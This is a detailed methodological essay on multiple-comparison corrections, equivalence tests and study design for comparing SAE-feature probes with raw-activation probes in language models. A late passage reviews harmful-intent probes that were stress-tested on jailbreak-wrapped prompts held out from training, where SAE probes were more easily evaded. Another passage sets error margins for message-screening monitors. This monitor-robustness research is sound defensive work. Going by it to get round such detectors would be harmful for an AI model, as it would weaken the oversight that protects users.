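An advantage too weak to reach significance at any one layer may still show up as a run of neighbouring layers that all favour the same method. In 2007, Maris and Oostenveld developed a test for such patterns in recordings of electrical and magnetic brain activity, where neighbouring sensors and moments are also correlated. *MEG/EEG Group Analysis With Brainstorm*, for instance, applies it to 16 people's responses to faces and scrambled images.

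Applied to layers, the test works as follows:

1. Compute a t-value at each layer and keep those beyond a starting threshold, such as 2.36 for eight datasets.
2. Join adjacent layers that passed with the same sign into clusters, and add up the t-values in each cluster.
3. Flip the signs of whole rows, form the clusters again, and record the largest total.
4. Compare each real cluster with these largest totals.

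Suppose the t-values at layers 12 to 17 are 2.5, 2.9, 3.4, 3.1, 2.6 and 2.4, and those at the surrounding layers are below 2. These six layers form a cluster with a total of 16.9. If fewer than 5% of the sign patterns produce a cluster total at least that large, the cluster is significant, even if no single layer passes a layer-by-layer correction.

The p-value belongs to the cluster's total, and the null hypothesis is that there is no difference at any layer, so the test does not show that SAE features start to help at layer 12. If the real difference is confined to layers 14 and 15, correlated noise can easily push neighbouring layers over the starting threshold. The cluster's edges also depend on that threshold. At 3.0, the cluster would contain only layers 14 and 15. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* finds that cluster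 tests still control the family-wise error rate at different starting thresholds, because the size a cluster needs for significance changes as well. A team that needs to name a layer should use the maximum-statistic test on individual layers, or choose depth bins in advance.

### How studies of language models correct

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) ran the largest search among recent examples, looking for places in Mistral-7B where the activations arrange demographic groups as their real opinions do. For each pair of groups, Robbani measured how far apart their survey answers were and how far apart the model's activations were when a prompt described them. A location's score is the rank correlation between these two sets of distances. The search covered 1,089 locations: 33 points in the residual stream, 1,024 attention heads (the separate units within attention layers) and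 the outputs of 32 MLPs.

Robbani estimated what correlations chance could produce by shuffling the group labels of the survey distances 2,000 times and recording the highest correlation among the 1,024 heads each time. For the six kinds of group in the study, such as age combined with political party, the 95th percentile of these maxima was between 0.34 and 0.46. A correlation of 0.4 would look respectable for a single head, but can arise by chance when searching all 1,024. The maxima with the real labels were above these limits for all six kinds of group.

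The best head's score can pass the test and still be too high. For age and party, the best head had a correlation of 0.74, but this fell to around 0.6 when Robbani chose the head on one part of the data and scored it on another. For race and religion, the correlation fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32.

One of Robbani's claims has the same arithmetic problem as the eight datasets. A single head in layer 11 scored between 0.33 and 0.67 on all six kinds of group, and Robbani reports that each result survives a Bonferroni correction for 1,024 heads. That correction requires p-values below 0.00005, which would take at least 20,000 permutations. This test used 1,000, so its p-values cannot go below about 0.001. The weakest of the six results, 0.33 for race and religion, would not be significant by the maximum-statistic test, because the chance limits were 0.34 or higher.

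Other studies use the simpler procedures. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) asked whether multilingual models use the same activation dimensions for grammar in different languages. They tested each pair of languages with a permutation test and applied Holm's procedure. In m-BERT, the overlap for grammatical number was significant in 40% of 666 language pairs, but the overlap for verb mood was significant in none of 105. Leckie and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg when they tested, at every second layer of several models, whether the activation for the next animal's name is weaker before a change of category. This suits their question, which is over what range of depth the effect appears, because one false positive among many layers would not change the answer much.

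Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) use both kinds of control in *Saying, Not Knowing*, a study of how compressing a model's weights affects its knowledge of rare words. They declared a family of 436 comparisons, applied Benjamini–Hochberg to all of them, and used Holm's procedure for their headline claims. A layer sweep could do the same, controlling the false discovery rate across the full grid and the family-wise error rate for the few results in the abstract.

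A valid correction can also leave the conclusion unchanged. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect questions that a model lacks the information to answer. They tested their weakest headline result, an AUC of 0.686 on 423 examples, against a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/49, or about 0.001, to allow for a search over up to 49 layers. The p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹³. But this test compared the probe with guessing, and a working probe passes such a test easily. Differences between two good probes are much smaller, so the correction can change the result. For example, a lead of 0.010 in AUC with a standard error of 0.005 is significant as a single test but falls far short of the threshold for 49 layers.

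### Knockoffs for selecting SAE features

Corrections are harder to choose for SAE features, which number in the thousands and are correlated in complicated ways. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) proposes using Model-X knockoffs, a method from statistics. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the original. It is built without using the labels, so it can predict them only through its resemblance to real features.

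Enkhbayar trained one logistic regression on the original features and their knockoffs together, with an L1 penalty. The statistic for feature j is

Wⱼ = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its knockoff|

If the feature adds nothing to what the others reveal about the label, Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects all features with Wⱼ ≥ t, where t is the smallest value for which

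(1 + number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of features with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

and q is the target for the false discovery rate.

The method selected 129 of 512 features on film-review sentences, using activations from one layer of the small model Pythia-70M and a target of q = 0.1. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the 75% does not follow, because the method can miss a useful feature when there is too little data or when another feature carries the same information. The target limits the average proportion of false selections over repeated studies, so more than 10% of these 129 could be false.

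The guarantee also requires knowing the distribution of the features. Enkhbayar approximated it with a normal distribution, which is a poor match for features that are zero on most texts. Enkhbayar also considered only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, which left out rare features that may be the most specific. This choice did not use the labels, so it does not by itself create false positives.

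Knockoffs could provide a more defensible way to select features for SAE probes than ranking them by class averages. Determining whether the selected features work better than raw activations still requires a comparison on separate test data.

### What belongs in the family

Every correction depends on which tests the team counts. A grid of 26 layers, two SAE widths, three numbers of selected features and two metrics contains 312 tests after averaging over datasets, which gives a Bonferroni threshold of 0.00016. If the team also tests each dataset separately, there are thousands of tests.

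The claim being made is the best guide to which tests need correction. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, gives the example of a medical treatment tested on five outcomes. If success on any one outcome is enough for approval, an ineffective treatment has about a 23% chance of being approved when the tests are uncorrected. If approval requires success on all five, no correction is necessary. Similarly, if a paper claims that SAE features outperform raw activations at some layer, the family of tests to correct includes every layer at which a win would have counted. Each test can use the 5% level if the claim is that SAE features win at every layer, because all the tests have to succeed.

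By this reasoning, SAE widths, sparsity levels and metrics belong in the family if the team would have reported a win on any of them. Accuracy and AUC from the same probes are strongly correlated, so a Bonferroni correction over both loses power unnecessarily. *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2016) handles correlated measurements with synchronized permutations, which apply the same rearrangement to every measurement. For probes, the team would flip a dataset's signs together across all layers, SAEs and metrics, then take the maximum over everything it searched.

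Runs left out of the paper also count as tests. If a team tried four SAE collections and reported only the one that worked, correcting for that collection's layers alone is not enough. Frane adds that when no specific tests were planned, the number of tests the researchers might have run is unknown, and no correction can fully account for it. A planned second test can also count even if it is never run. Pawitan and Sjölander describe a scientist who gets z = 2.1 from 100 samples and would have collected 100 more if the result had not been significant. The threshold for that plan is 2.18 rather than 1.96, so the result is not significant. A team that adds datasets until the SAE probe wins has the same problem.

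Which tests belong to a family is partly a matter of convention. Pawitan and Sjölander point out that researchers could avoid corrections by splitting their results into separate papers, and that geneticists correct for about a million genetic variants but usually do so separately for each trait they study. Frane accepts that the choice is "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary", like the choice of a sample size. Since readers may define the family differently, it helps to publish the uncorrected p-values and the number of tests along with the corrected results.

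A single summary test needs no correction if it is chosen before anyone sees the results. It could test the average difference over all layers or the difference at one fixed layer. Pawitan and Sjölander illustrate this with a cancer drug trial that measured ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value, 0.007, was for a measure of how well patients function in daily life. Correcting for ten tests raises it to 0.07. If the researchers had chosen that measure as their main interest in advance, the p-value of 0.007 would have needed no correction.

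In a similar case involving layers, Robbani tested whether the model uses what it represents about a group. The study copied activations from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another and measured whether the answers moved towards the first group's real opinions. For groups defined by race and ideology, the effect was strongest at layer 11, with a p-value of 0.066 after correcting for the search over 32 layers. But the first part of the study had already singled out layer 11, and testing it as a fixed layer gave a p-value of 0.0020, which remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for the paper's 12 fixed-layer tests. Correcting for the search multiplied the p-value by about 33, slightly more than the Bonferroni factor of 32, which suggests that the effects at different layers were only weakly correlated.

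Planned tests also need correction, because 26 planned tests produce as many false positives as 26 unplanned ones. Many textbooks exempt planned tests, but Frane finds no scientific basis for this. Planning helps because the team then knows how many tests are in the family. The team can also plan an order, for example testing the average over layers first and individual depth bins only if that result is significant. If the team stops at the first nonsignificant result, each test can use the full 5% level.

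A plan is more convincing if others can check it. Kamiński and colleagues saved their decision rules in a version-controlled repository before each analysis and published the timestamps. They acknowledge that they kept this record themselves, that they ran some analyses within minutes of saving the rules, and that they amended one rule before running the analysis it applied to.

### The case against routine correction

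Some statisticians and epidemiologists think that researchers should not routinely correct for multiple comparisons. The best-known statement of this view is Rothman's *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). Corrections reduce false positives but increase the number of missed effects. Rothman argues that they rest on a "universal null hypothesis", that chance is the first explanation for everything observed, which contradicts the premise of empirical research that nature follows regular laws. He thinks scientists should follow up leads that may turn out to be wrong, because otherwise they will miss important findings. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* (1998) adds that a correction makes the meaning of one finding depend on how many other tests the researchers ran.

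Frane replies that the corrections do not depend on a universal null hypothesis. Bonferroni limits false positives whichever null hypotheses are true, and without correction, two true ones are enough to nearly double the error rate. The objection that corrections miss real effects could be used to justify any significance level, since a looser one finds more. Frane instead recommends a larger sample or, if that is impossible, describing the result as a trend that needs confirmation.

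Much of this disagreement is about the purpose of a study. If a team sweeps 26 layers to decide where to train a better SAE, a false lead wastes some computing time, and missing a useful layer may be worse. If the team publishes the claim that SAE features outperform raw activations at layer 19, other people will build on that layer. Pawitan and Sjölander treat exploratory results as provisional and prefer methods that estimate how many of them are real. In the cancer trial, one such method gives 95% confidence that at least one of the three smallest p-values reflects a real effect, but it doesn't identify which one.

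Gelman and colleagues object for a different reason. They rarely believe that a true difference is exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about results with the wrong sign or a greatly exaggerated size. This reasoning fits probes well, since probes trained on different inputs will almost never have exactly the same true AUC. But running many tests is still a problem. When the true difference is tiny, a two-sided test at the 5% level significantly favors the worse method almost 2.5% of the time. Over 26 independent layers, the chance of at least one such error approaches 48%.

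Their solution is partial pooling. Instead of widening each layer's confidence interval, a multilevel model moves the estimates towards each other. If yₗ is the observed difference at layer l with standard error σ, and the true differences vary around a mean μ with standard deviation τ, the pooled estimate is

(μ/τ² + yₗ/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²)

Suppose the SAE probe leads by 0.020 at its best layer with a standard error of 0.010, the average lead is 0.002 and τ is 0.005. Pooling reduces the estimate to 0.0056, with a standard deviation of 0.0045, whereas correcting the p-values would leave it at 0.020. The pooled lead is 1.25 standard deviations from zero, down from two standard errors before pooling, and its size is more believable.

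Gelman and colleagues tested partial pooling in simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools, where the true effects differed little compared with the noise. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of 1,000 runs, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With partial pooling, 5% of runs had at least one significant difference, and 89% of these had the right sign.

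Pooling suits layers less well than schools. The formula assumes that each layer has its own independent error, but most of the noise in a sweep comes from the datasets, which all layers share. In the invented grid, the layers differ by much more than their separate noise, so pooling would lower the lead at layer 19 only from 0.0053 to about 0.0048. The lead would still be only about one standard error from zero, because pooling across layers cannot remove luck in the choice of datasets. A suitable model needs terms for datasets as well as layers. The simplest version also treats layers as interchangeable, although layer 19 should resemble layer 20 more than layer 3. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that more structured problems like this take more work.

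They accept corrections in some cases. One study reported that attractive parents have more daughters, with a p-value of 0.015. They count 20 such comparisons that the data allowed, and real differences in sex ratios are tiny, so they consider a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025 reasonable there. For a team that only wants to know whether one layer's advantage could be due to chance, the maximum-statistic test is simpler than a multilevel model and requires fewer assumptions. Partial pooling is more useful when the team wants to estimate the size of the advantage at each layer.

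### What correction cannot repair

A correction for many tests assumes that each test is valid. Robbani's copying experiment used 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair, or 240 items. Treating the items as independent and correcting for the search over 32 layers gives a p-value of 0.0005 for race and ideology, and significant results for four of the six kinds of group. But the 20 items in a pair share the same two groups, so they aren't independent. With the pair as the unit and the same correction for 32 layers, the p-value of 0.0005 becomes 0.066, and none of the six results is significant. A team studying SAE features would make the same mistake if it corrected for the number of layers but used test examples as the sample for a claim about datasets in general.

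A correction also cannot make up for a weak baseline. If an SAE probe leads because of better pooling, its lead can pass any threshold and still be little evidence about SAE features. A different baseline raised the same problem for the probes of Kamiński and colleagues, which detected unanswerable questions in conversations far better than a search over 49 layers could produce by chance. A classifier that used only the words of the user's messages did about equally well. When the researchers compared conversations at the same turn, its AUC was 0.79, against 0.79 to 0.81 for the probes.

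One of the same study's conclusions changes with the layer for reasons unrelated to chance. Under a rule fixed in advance, four of six models appeared to represent different kinds of unanswerable question separately when the researchers used one common layer for all datasets, and all six did when they chose a layer for each training dataset. A stricter significance threshold would not settle which of these layers is right to compare.

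## When the lack of a winner is evidence of no difference

An experiment that is too small will usually find no significant difference between SAE features and raw activations, even when one method is better. So when no layer passes a correction for multiple tests, that alone doesn't show that the two methods work equally well.

In the invented grid from the background section, the average difference over all layers is −0.0025 (p = 0.59). The 90% interval runs from −0.011 to +0.006, so the data are still consistent with a loss of 0.01 in AUC, which many engineers would care about.

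Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, measured how often a non-significant result comes with evidence of no practical difference. They compared five classifiers in pairs on each of 54 datasets and treated accuracy differences below one percentage point as negligible. Of the 540 comparisons, 341 were not significant. Only 74 of these (22%) had at least a 95% probability of a negligible difference, given the data, and the other 267 were undecided.

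### How many datasets it takes to find a difference

The power of a paired t-test over datasets depends on the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences between datasets. If this ratio is d, a test at the 5% level with 80% power needs about

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

datasets. For d = 0.3, this gives 87, or about 90 after allowing for the standard deviation being an estimate. A sign test needs about 190 datasets to detect a method that truly wins on 60% of them.

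With eight datasets, the t-test has 80% power only for differences of at least about 1.2 standard deviations. In the comparison of sparse codes with raw activations, that is 0.22 accuracy points for DL-FISTA and 0.78 for the Top-K SAE, whose results vary more. If the SAE truly lowered accuracy by half a point on average, the test would detect it less than half the time.

Corrections for multiple tests reduce power further. With 90 datasets and a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations, a Bonferroni correction for 26 layers lowers the power at each layer from 80% to about 37%. With eight datasets and a true difference of 1.2 standard deviations, the correction lowers it to about 20%. A sweep can therefore find no significant difference at any layer even if SAE features help at several.

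### The equivalence margin and the two one-sided tests

No statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out. Researchers can show only that it is too small to matter. To do so, they first choose an equivalence margin δ, the largest difference that would still count as no practical difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which reverses the usual burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the methods differ by at least δ, and the data have to rule this out in both directions:

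t₁ = (d̄ + δ) / SE and t₂ = (d̄ − δ) / SE

Here d̄ is the average difference and SE is its standard error. A large positive t₁ rules out a loss of δ or more, and a large negative t₂ rules out a gain of δ or more. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the methods are equivalent within the margin. The p-value of the whole procedure is the larger of the two p-values. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses 5%.

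DL-FISTA scores 0.176 points higher than the raw probe on average, with a standard error of 0.068. With a margin of half a point, t₁ is 9.9 and t₂ is −4.7, so the TOST p-value is about 0.001. The ordinary t-test gave p = 0.04 for the same data. The two results are compatible because DL-FISTA appears to be slightly better, but by less than half a point.

The eight datasets come from only five sources, so the table also gives the results after averaging within each source. All numbers are in accuracy points.

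| Comparison with the raw probe | Average difference | 90% interval | Result for a margin of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL-FISTA, eight datasets | +0.18 | +0.05 to +0.31 | Equivalent |
| DL-FISTA, five sources | +0.14 | −0.07 to +0.35 | Equivalent |
| Top-K SAE, eight datasets | −0.99 | −1.44 to −0.53 | Worse by more than the margin |
| Top-K SAE, five sources | −0.75 | −1.40 to −0.10 | Undecided |

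After averaging by source, there is no longer evidence that DL-FISTA is better than the raw probe, but there is still evidence that any average difference is below half a point. For the Top-K SAE, it is unclear after averaging whether the loss exceeds this half-point margin. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* did not set a margin, so half a point is only an illustration. With a margin of 0.3 points, DL-FISTA would narrowly fail the equivalence test on the eight datasets.

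Showing equivalence can take more data than finding a difference. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, re-examined a comparison of two ways to train an image model, with two training runs of each. The average AUCs differed by only 0.006, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to +0.043, far beyond the equivalence margin of 0.01. They estimated by simulation that two runs per method would have about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence, even if the methods were identical. An 80% chance would take about 12 runs per method if the methods were identical, and about 42 if the true difference were the observed 0.006.

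An equivalence result also applies only to the methods as the researchers set them up. Carmichael used TOST to compare linear probes with small neural networks across ten models, and found them equivalent within ±0.03 on a correlation scale. In a separate comparison, networks with tuned settings scored more than 0.03 higher than the linear probes in eight of 11 cases. The ±0.03 margin was also fairly loose, since the probes mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.3.

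### Tiny differences with enormous effect sizes

The opposite mistake is to treat a clearly detectable difference as an important one. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026), Baker and Li studied SAEs that treat each feature as a random variable with a mean and a variance. With the variance fixed, the training objective is mathematically the same as that of a Top-K SAE with an L2 penalty on its features. They trained each version with 13 random seeds to test whether the two also behaved the same.

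In one comparison, with two implementation details still unmatched, one version explained 82.8% of the variance in the activations and the other 84.6%. The standard deviation between seeds was only about 0.1 percentage points, so Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation, was 16.5. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Baker and Li explain that d measures how cleanly two groups of seeds separate, not how much the difference matters, and they give the raw differences where these are important.

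A tiny difference between probes can also have a large d. If AUC varies across retraining runs with a standard deviation of 0.0002, an SAE probe that leads by 0.002 has a d of 10. Even across datasets, DL-FISTA's advantage over the raw probe has a d of 0.91 but amounts to about 18 more correct answers in 10,000. The margin for probes should therefore be set in accuracy points, AUC or error counts, not in standard deviations.

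After Baker and Li matched all the implementation details, the two versions differed by 0.03 points of variance explained (p = 0.39). They note that they failed to detect a difference but did not formally test for equivalence. Their seed variation gives a 90% interval of roughly −0.10 to +0.04 points, so an equivalence test with a strict margin would have succeeded. However, this result covers only retraining at one layer of one small model.

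### Probabilities of better, worse and equivalent

A Bayesian analysis can give each possible conclusion a probability. Benavoli and colleagues adapt the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for this, using a *region of practical equivalence* from −δ to +δ. The test works as follows:

1. Give each dataset's difference a random weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Include one artificial difference of zero, with half the usual weight on average, as the prior.
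2. Average every pair of differences, including each with itself, and give each average the product of the two weights.
3. Add up the weights of the averages that fall below, inside and above the region, and record which of the three has the largest total.
4. Repeat this many times (150,000 in their case). The share of repetitions in which each one comes first is its probability.

With a margin of half a point, the Bayesian test gives a probability of about 95% that the Top-K SAE is worse than raw activations, 5% that they are equivalent and 0% that the SAE is better. Like the ordinary test, it assumes that the datasets are independent. Using the five source averages instead of the eight datasets changes the probabilities to 60%, 40% and 0%.

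For DL-FISTA on the eight datasets, the test gives a 100% probability of equivalence. This is too high, because the test only reweights the observed differences, none of which exceeds half a point. Replacing the artificial zero with a very large advantage for DL-FISTA lowers the probability to about 98%. This kind of check is worthwhile whenever there are few datasets.

The method separates results that look alike in an ordinary test. These are three of the comparisons that Benavoli and colleagues made over all 54 datasets, with a margin of one point:

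| Methods compared | p-value | First better | Equivalent | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes and a decision tree | 0.46 | 0.228 | 0.004 | 0.768 |
| Two extensions of naive Bayes | 0.65 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| Two versions of the decision tree | <0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The first two pairs have no significant winner, but only the second is probably equivalent. The third has a highly significant winner, but its advantage is negligible. Significant but negligible differences become more common as studies grow. In simulations with two almost identical classifiers, *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) found that the signed-rank test gave a significant result about 25% of the time with 50 datasets. Under the paper's Bayesian model, which also uses the noise within each dataset, the probability that the classifiers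 were equivalent rose as datasets were added.

### A Bayes factor for a win count

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. For a count of wins, one hypothesis is that each method has a 50% chance of winning on any dataset. The other is that the true win rate is something else, and it needs a prior that says how plausible each rate is. If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible, every possible number of wins from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1), and the Bayes factor in favour of a difference is

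BF = [1 / (n + 1)] / [C(n, w) / 2ⁿ]

DL-FISTA won on six of eight datasets, so BF = (1/9) / (28/256) = 1.02. This record is about equally likely under both hypotheses, so someone who gave them even odds before the experiment should still do so afterwards. Some readers, however, might take the sign test's p-value of 0.29 to mean that the methods are equal.

With more datasets, the conclusion can depend on the prior. Suppose an SAE probe wins on 64 of 113 datasets, which gives a sign-test p-value of about 0.19. With the flat prior, the data favour equal chances by 3.2 to 1. With a prior that puts about 95% of its weight on win rates between 40% and 60%, the data favour a difference by 1.2 to 1. The flat prior gives a lot of weight to win rates such as 90%, which the data rule out, so it makes the observed count unlikely under the hypothesis of a difference. The second prior is more realistic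 for two good probes, and with it the result provides almost no evidence either way.

Even strong evidence for a 50% win rate would not show that the two methods are equivalent, because each could win by a wide margin on half the datasets. Benavoli and colleagues generally prefer to estimate the size of the difference.

### Choosing a margin for probes

The margin should be the smallest difference that would change a decision. In medicine, patients can help set it. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a 100 mm pain scale on which a 9 mm change is the point where people with back pain say they feel slightly better rather than the same. Engineers can set the margin by asking what they would give up for a better probe.

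The choice of margin depends partly on how much extra work a method requires. A raw probe computes one weighted sum for each activation vector, while DL-FISTA needs a 200-step search first. A gain of 0.18 points would rarely justify that search, so a margin of half a point seems reasonable. Knopov and Shvai similarly explain that they chose a margin of 0.01 because the newer training method was harder to implement and tune, and a smaller gain would not have been worth the trouble.

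A team that wants to see which concepts a classifier relies on may prefer an SAE probe even if it is slightly less accurate. The team then needs only the first of the two one-sided tests, called a non-inferiority test, to show that the loss is smaller than the margin. A team willing to give up 1.5 accuracy points for interpretable features could accept the Top-K SAE on either version of the data, since the lower ends of its intervals, −1.44 and −1.40, are both above −1.5.

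For a monitor, the margin should be based on how many errors are acceptable at the threshold it will use. Carmichael, for example, measured how many of a model's errors a probe caught when it could flag 20% of the answers. Suppose a monitor screens a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. If the share of harmful messages it catches falls by one percentage point, it misses ten more each day. If its false positive rate rises by 0.1 percentage points, people have to review about 1,000 more harmless messages each day. Two probes with nearly the same AUC can differ by more than this at a particular threshold.

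The same margin may not suit every dataset. On Europarl, the raw probe misclassifies only 0.06% of examples, so losing half a percentage point of accuracy would multiply the errors by more than nine. Equivalence is also easier to establish on datasets where both probes are nearly perfect, because their scores cannot differ by much. A convincing test of equivalence therefore needs tasks on which a difference could have appeared.

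Averages can hide differences between test sets, just as they can between layers. In the comparison that Knopov and Shvai re-examined, the two methods' averages over five test sets differed by 0.006, but one method was ahead by 0.028 on one set and behind by 0.012 on another.

### What to decide before the experiment

Someone who chooses the margin after seeing the results can make it just wide enough to contain the interval. To prevent this, researchers can preregister the study by recording the main decisions before the experiment, ideally somewhere public. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) uses a different measure of evidence, called an e-value, to develop tests for margins chosen later. With an ordinary TOST, publishing the 90% interval at least lets readers apply their own margin.

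The plan should name one primary claim, such as that the SAE probe's AUC at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B is within 0.01 of the raw probe's, on average over datasets from separate sources. It should also fix the SAE, the number of selected features, the pooling method and the test. Results at other layers can then be secondary, corrected for multiple comparisons with a method such as Holm's or Benjamini–Hochberg.

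A claim that the methods are equivalent at every planned layer needs no correction for multiple comparisons, just as a claim that SAE features win at every layer needs none. An ordinary TOST at the 5% level is therefore enough for each layer. Searching for the layer with the smallest gap and then declaring equivalence there is the same mistake as reporting only the layer with the largest lead.

The number of datasets follows from the margin and the expected spread. For a paired comparison, the formula that Knopov and Shvai use for training runs becomes

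N = s² (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

for 80% power when the true difference is zero, where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences between datasets. With s = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, this gives 34 datasets, or 36 with a small-sample adjustment. If the true difference is 0.005, the study needs about 100. Halving the margin makes both the margin and any tolerable true difference harder to resolve: for methods that are truly equal, it quadruples the number of datasets.

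A small pilot study can supply an estimate of s, but planning directly from that estimate is risky. Knopov and Shvai tested this with 1,000 training runs of an image classifier. They used pilots of five runs per method to plan new experiments that were meant to have 80% power. The experiments established equivalence only 60% to 66% of the time, mostly because the pilots underestimated the variance. Planning with an upper confidence limit for the variance raised this to between 78% and 80%, but took about one and a half times as many runs. They recommend leaving the pilot runs out of the final test.

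An analysis plan can still leave room for unplanned comparisons. Baker and Li preregistered their metrics and main comparisons and used separate pilot runs to choose a training setting. When they designed a comparison after seeing earlier results, they labelled it exploratory. A team that finds an unexpected SAE advantage at layer 12 can also report it as exploratory and test it on new datasets.

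## What the published comparisons support

The most detailed evidence comparing SAE features with raw activations comes from the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues and the smaller table for DL-FISTA. Six other studies address the same question. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests. Gallifant and colleagues classified harmful and toxic text, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* covers whether a question is answerable. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector of personal information for a Japanese technology company. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on a few positive examples, and *SynthSAEBench* uses artificial activations.

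| Study | Layers reported | Reason for the choice | Tasks | Raw baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B: 20 | Most reliable results | Harmful intent | Linear probe |
| Gallifant and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B: 5, 12, 19; 9B: 9, 20, 31 | Early, middle and late | Jailbreaks, harmful prompts, toxicity | Logistic regression on the last token |
| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* | Gemma 2: 20, 31 | Released SAEs | Answerability, on five datasets | Linear probe |
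| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B: 12 | A middle layer | Personal information | Tree-based classifiers and attention probes |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | Gemma 2 9B: 20; Llama 3.3 70B: 50 | Earlier study's best layer; released SAE | Spam, honesty | Linear, attention and similarity probes |
| *SynthSAEBench* | None | Artificial data | 4,096 known features | Logistic regression |

None of the six studies tested every layer of a model, and only two report results for more than one layer per model, so the average-layer claim remains almost untested. Most of the results address the fixed-layer claim, but only loosely, because Smith and colleagues chose layer 20 after seeing how well probes performed. None of the studies reports a correction for multiple tests or a test of equivalence.

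### Tests on new kinds of text

Three of the studies test whether SAE features have the expected advantage on texts that differ from the training texts, and each gets a different result.

Smith and colleagues trained their probes on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts. They wrapped some of the harmful ones in jailbreaks, texts designed to make a model comply. Four jailbreaks appeared in training, and two others appeared only in the final test of 3,850 prompts. The test also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

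The raw probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

This result is evidence against SAE features at layer 20, but it is weak evidence about tasks on which raw probes leave more room for improvement. The raw probe scored 0.999, so an SAE probe could have beaten it by at most 0.001.

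The loss is too large to be noise from the choice of test prompts. The team also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe trailed the raw probe by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.039 to 0.048 on the new ones, depending on the SAE. If these are differences in AUC and half the test prompts were harmful, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.004 for the weaker probe. The SAE apparently discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. However, any claim about new jailbreaks in general rests on only two held-out jailbreaks, and a third might have given a different gap.

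SAE features did help the team find spurious clues in the data. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, which showed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues before the comparison, which presumably helped the raw probe to generalise as well. Smith and colleagues note that simpler methods might have found the same clues. They gave SAE research a lower priority after several other groups had reported negative results, and say that this experiment alone would not have led them to do so.

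The answerability study is harder to interpret. Its researchers searched for single SAE features that separate answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and tested them on four other datasets. At layer 31, the best features were about 80% accurate on SQuAD and the raw probe about 90%. Neither method was consistently better on the other datasets. Some SAE features matched the raw probe on one set of reading questions, and some did well on questions about celebrities, where the raw probe did badly. The SAE features did badly on yes-or-no questions. Both methods did well on equations at layer 31 and considerably worse at layer 20.

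The main results also use each feature's value before the SAE applies its threshold. That value is a weighted sum of the raw activations, so the probe is a probe on raw activations whose direction comes from the SAE. Repeating the analysis with the thresholded values gave fewer relevant features but the same overall pattern.

The transfer results have the same selection problem. The study tests several top features from SQuAD on each new dataset, and a reader who picks the one that transfers best is choosing by test score. When the researchers searched each dataset separately, they found a feature with over 80% accuracy on every one, but these were not the features selected on SQuAD. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* therefore supports the weak claim that each dataset has some SAE feature that works on it. An engineer who has labels only for SQuAD cannot find those features. Combining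 up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not transfer better than the best single feature. The raw probe's transfer also varied strongly between training splits, so the study does not show which method transfers better at either layer.

Goodfire reports a clear advantage for SAE probes, which found more of the personal information in real messages than raw probes or attention probes did. Goodfire builds interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its client Rakuten deployed the SAE probes to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of English and Japanese messages to its AI agents. To protect customers, Goodfire had trained the probes on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones.

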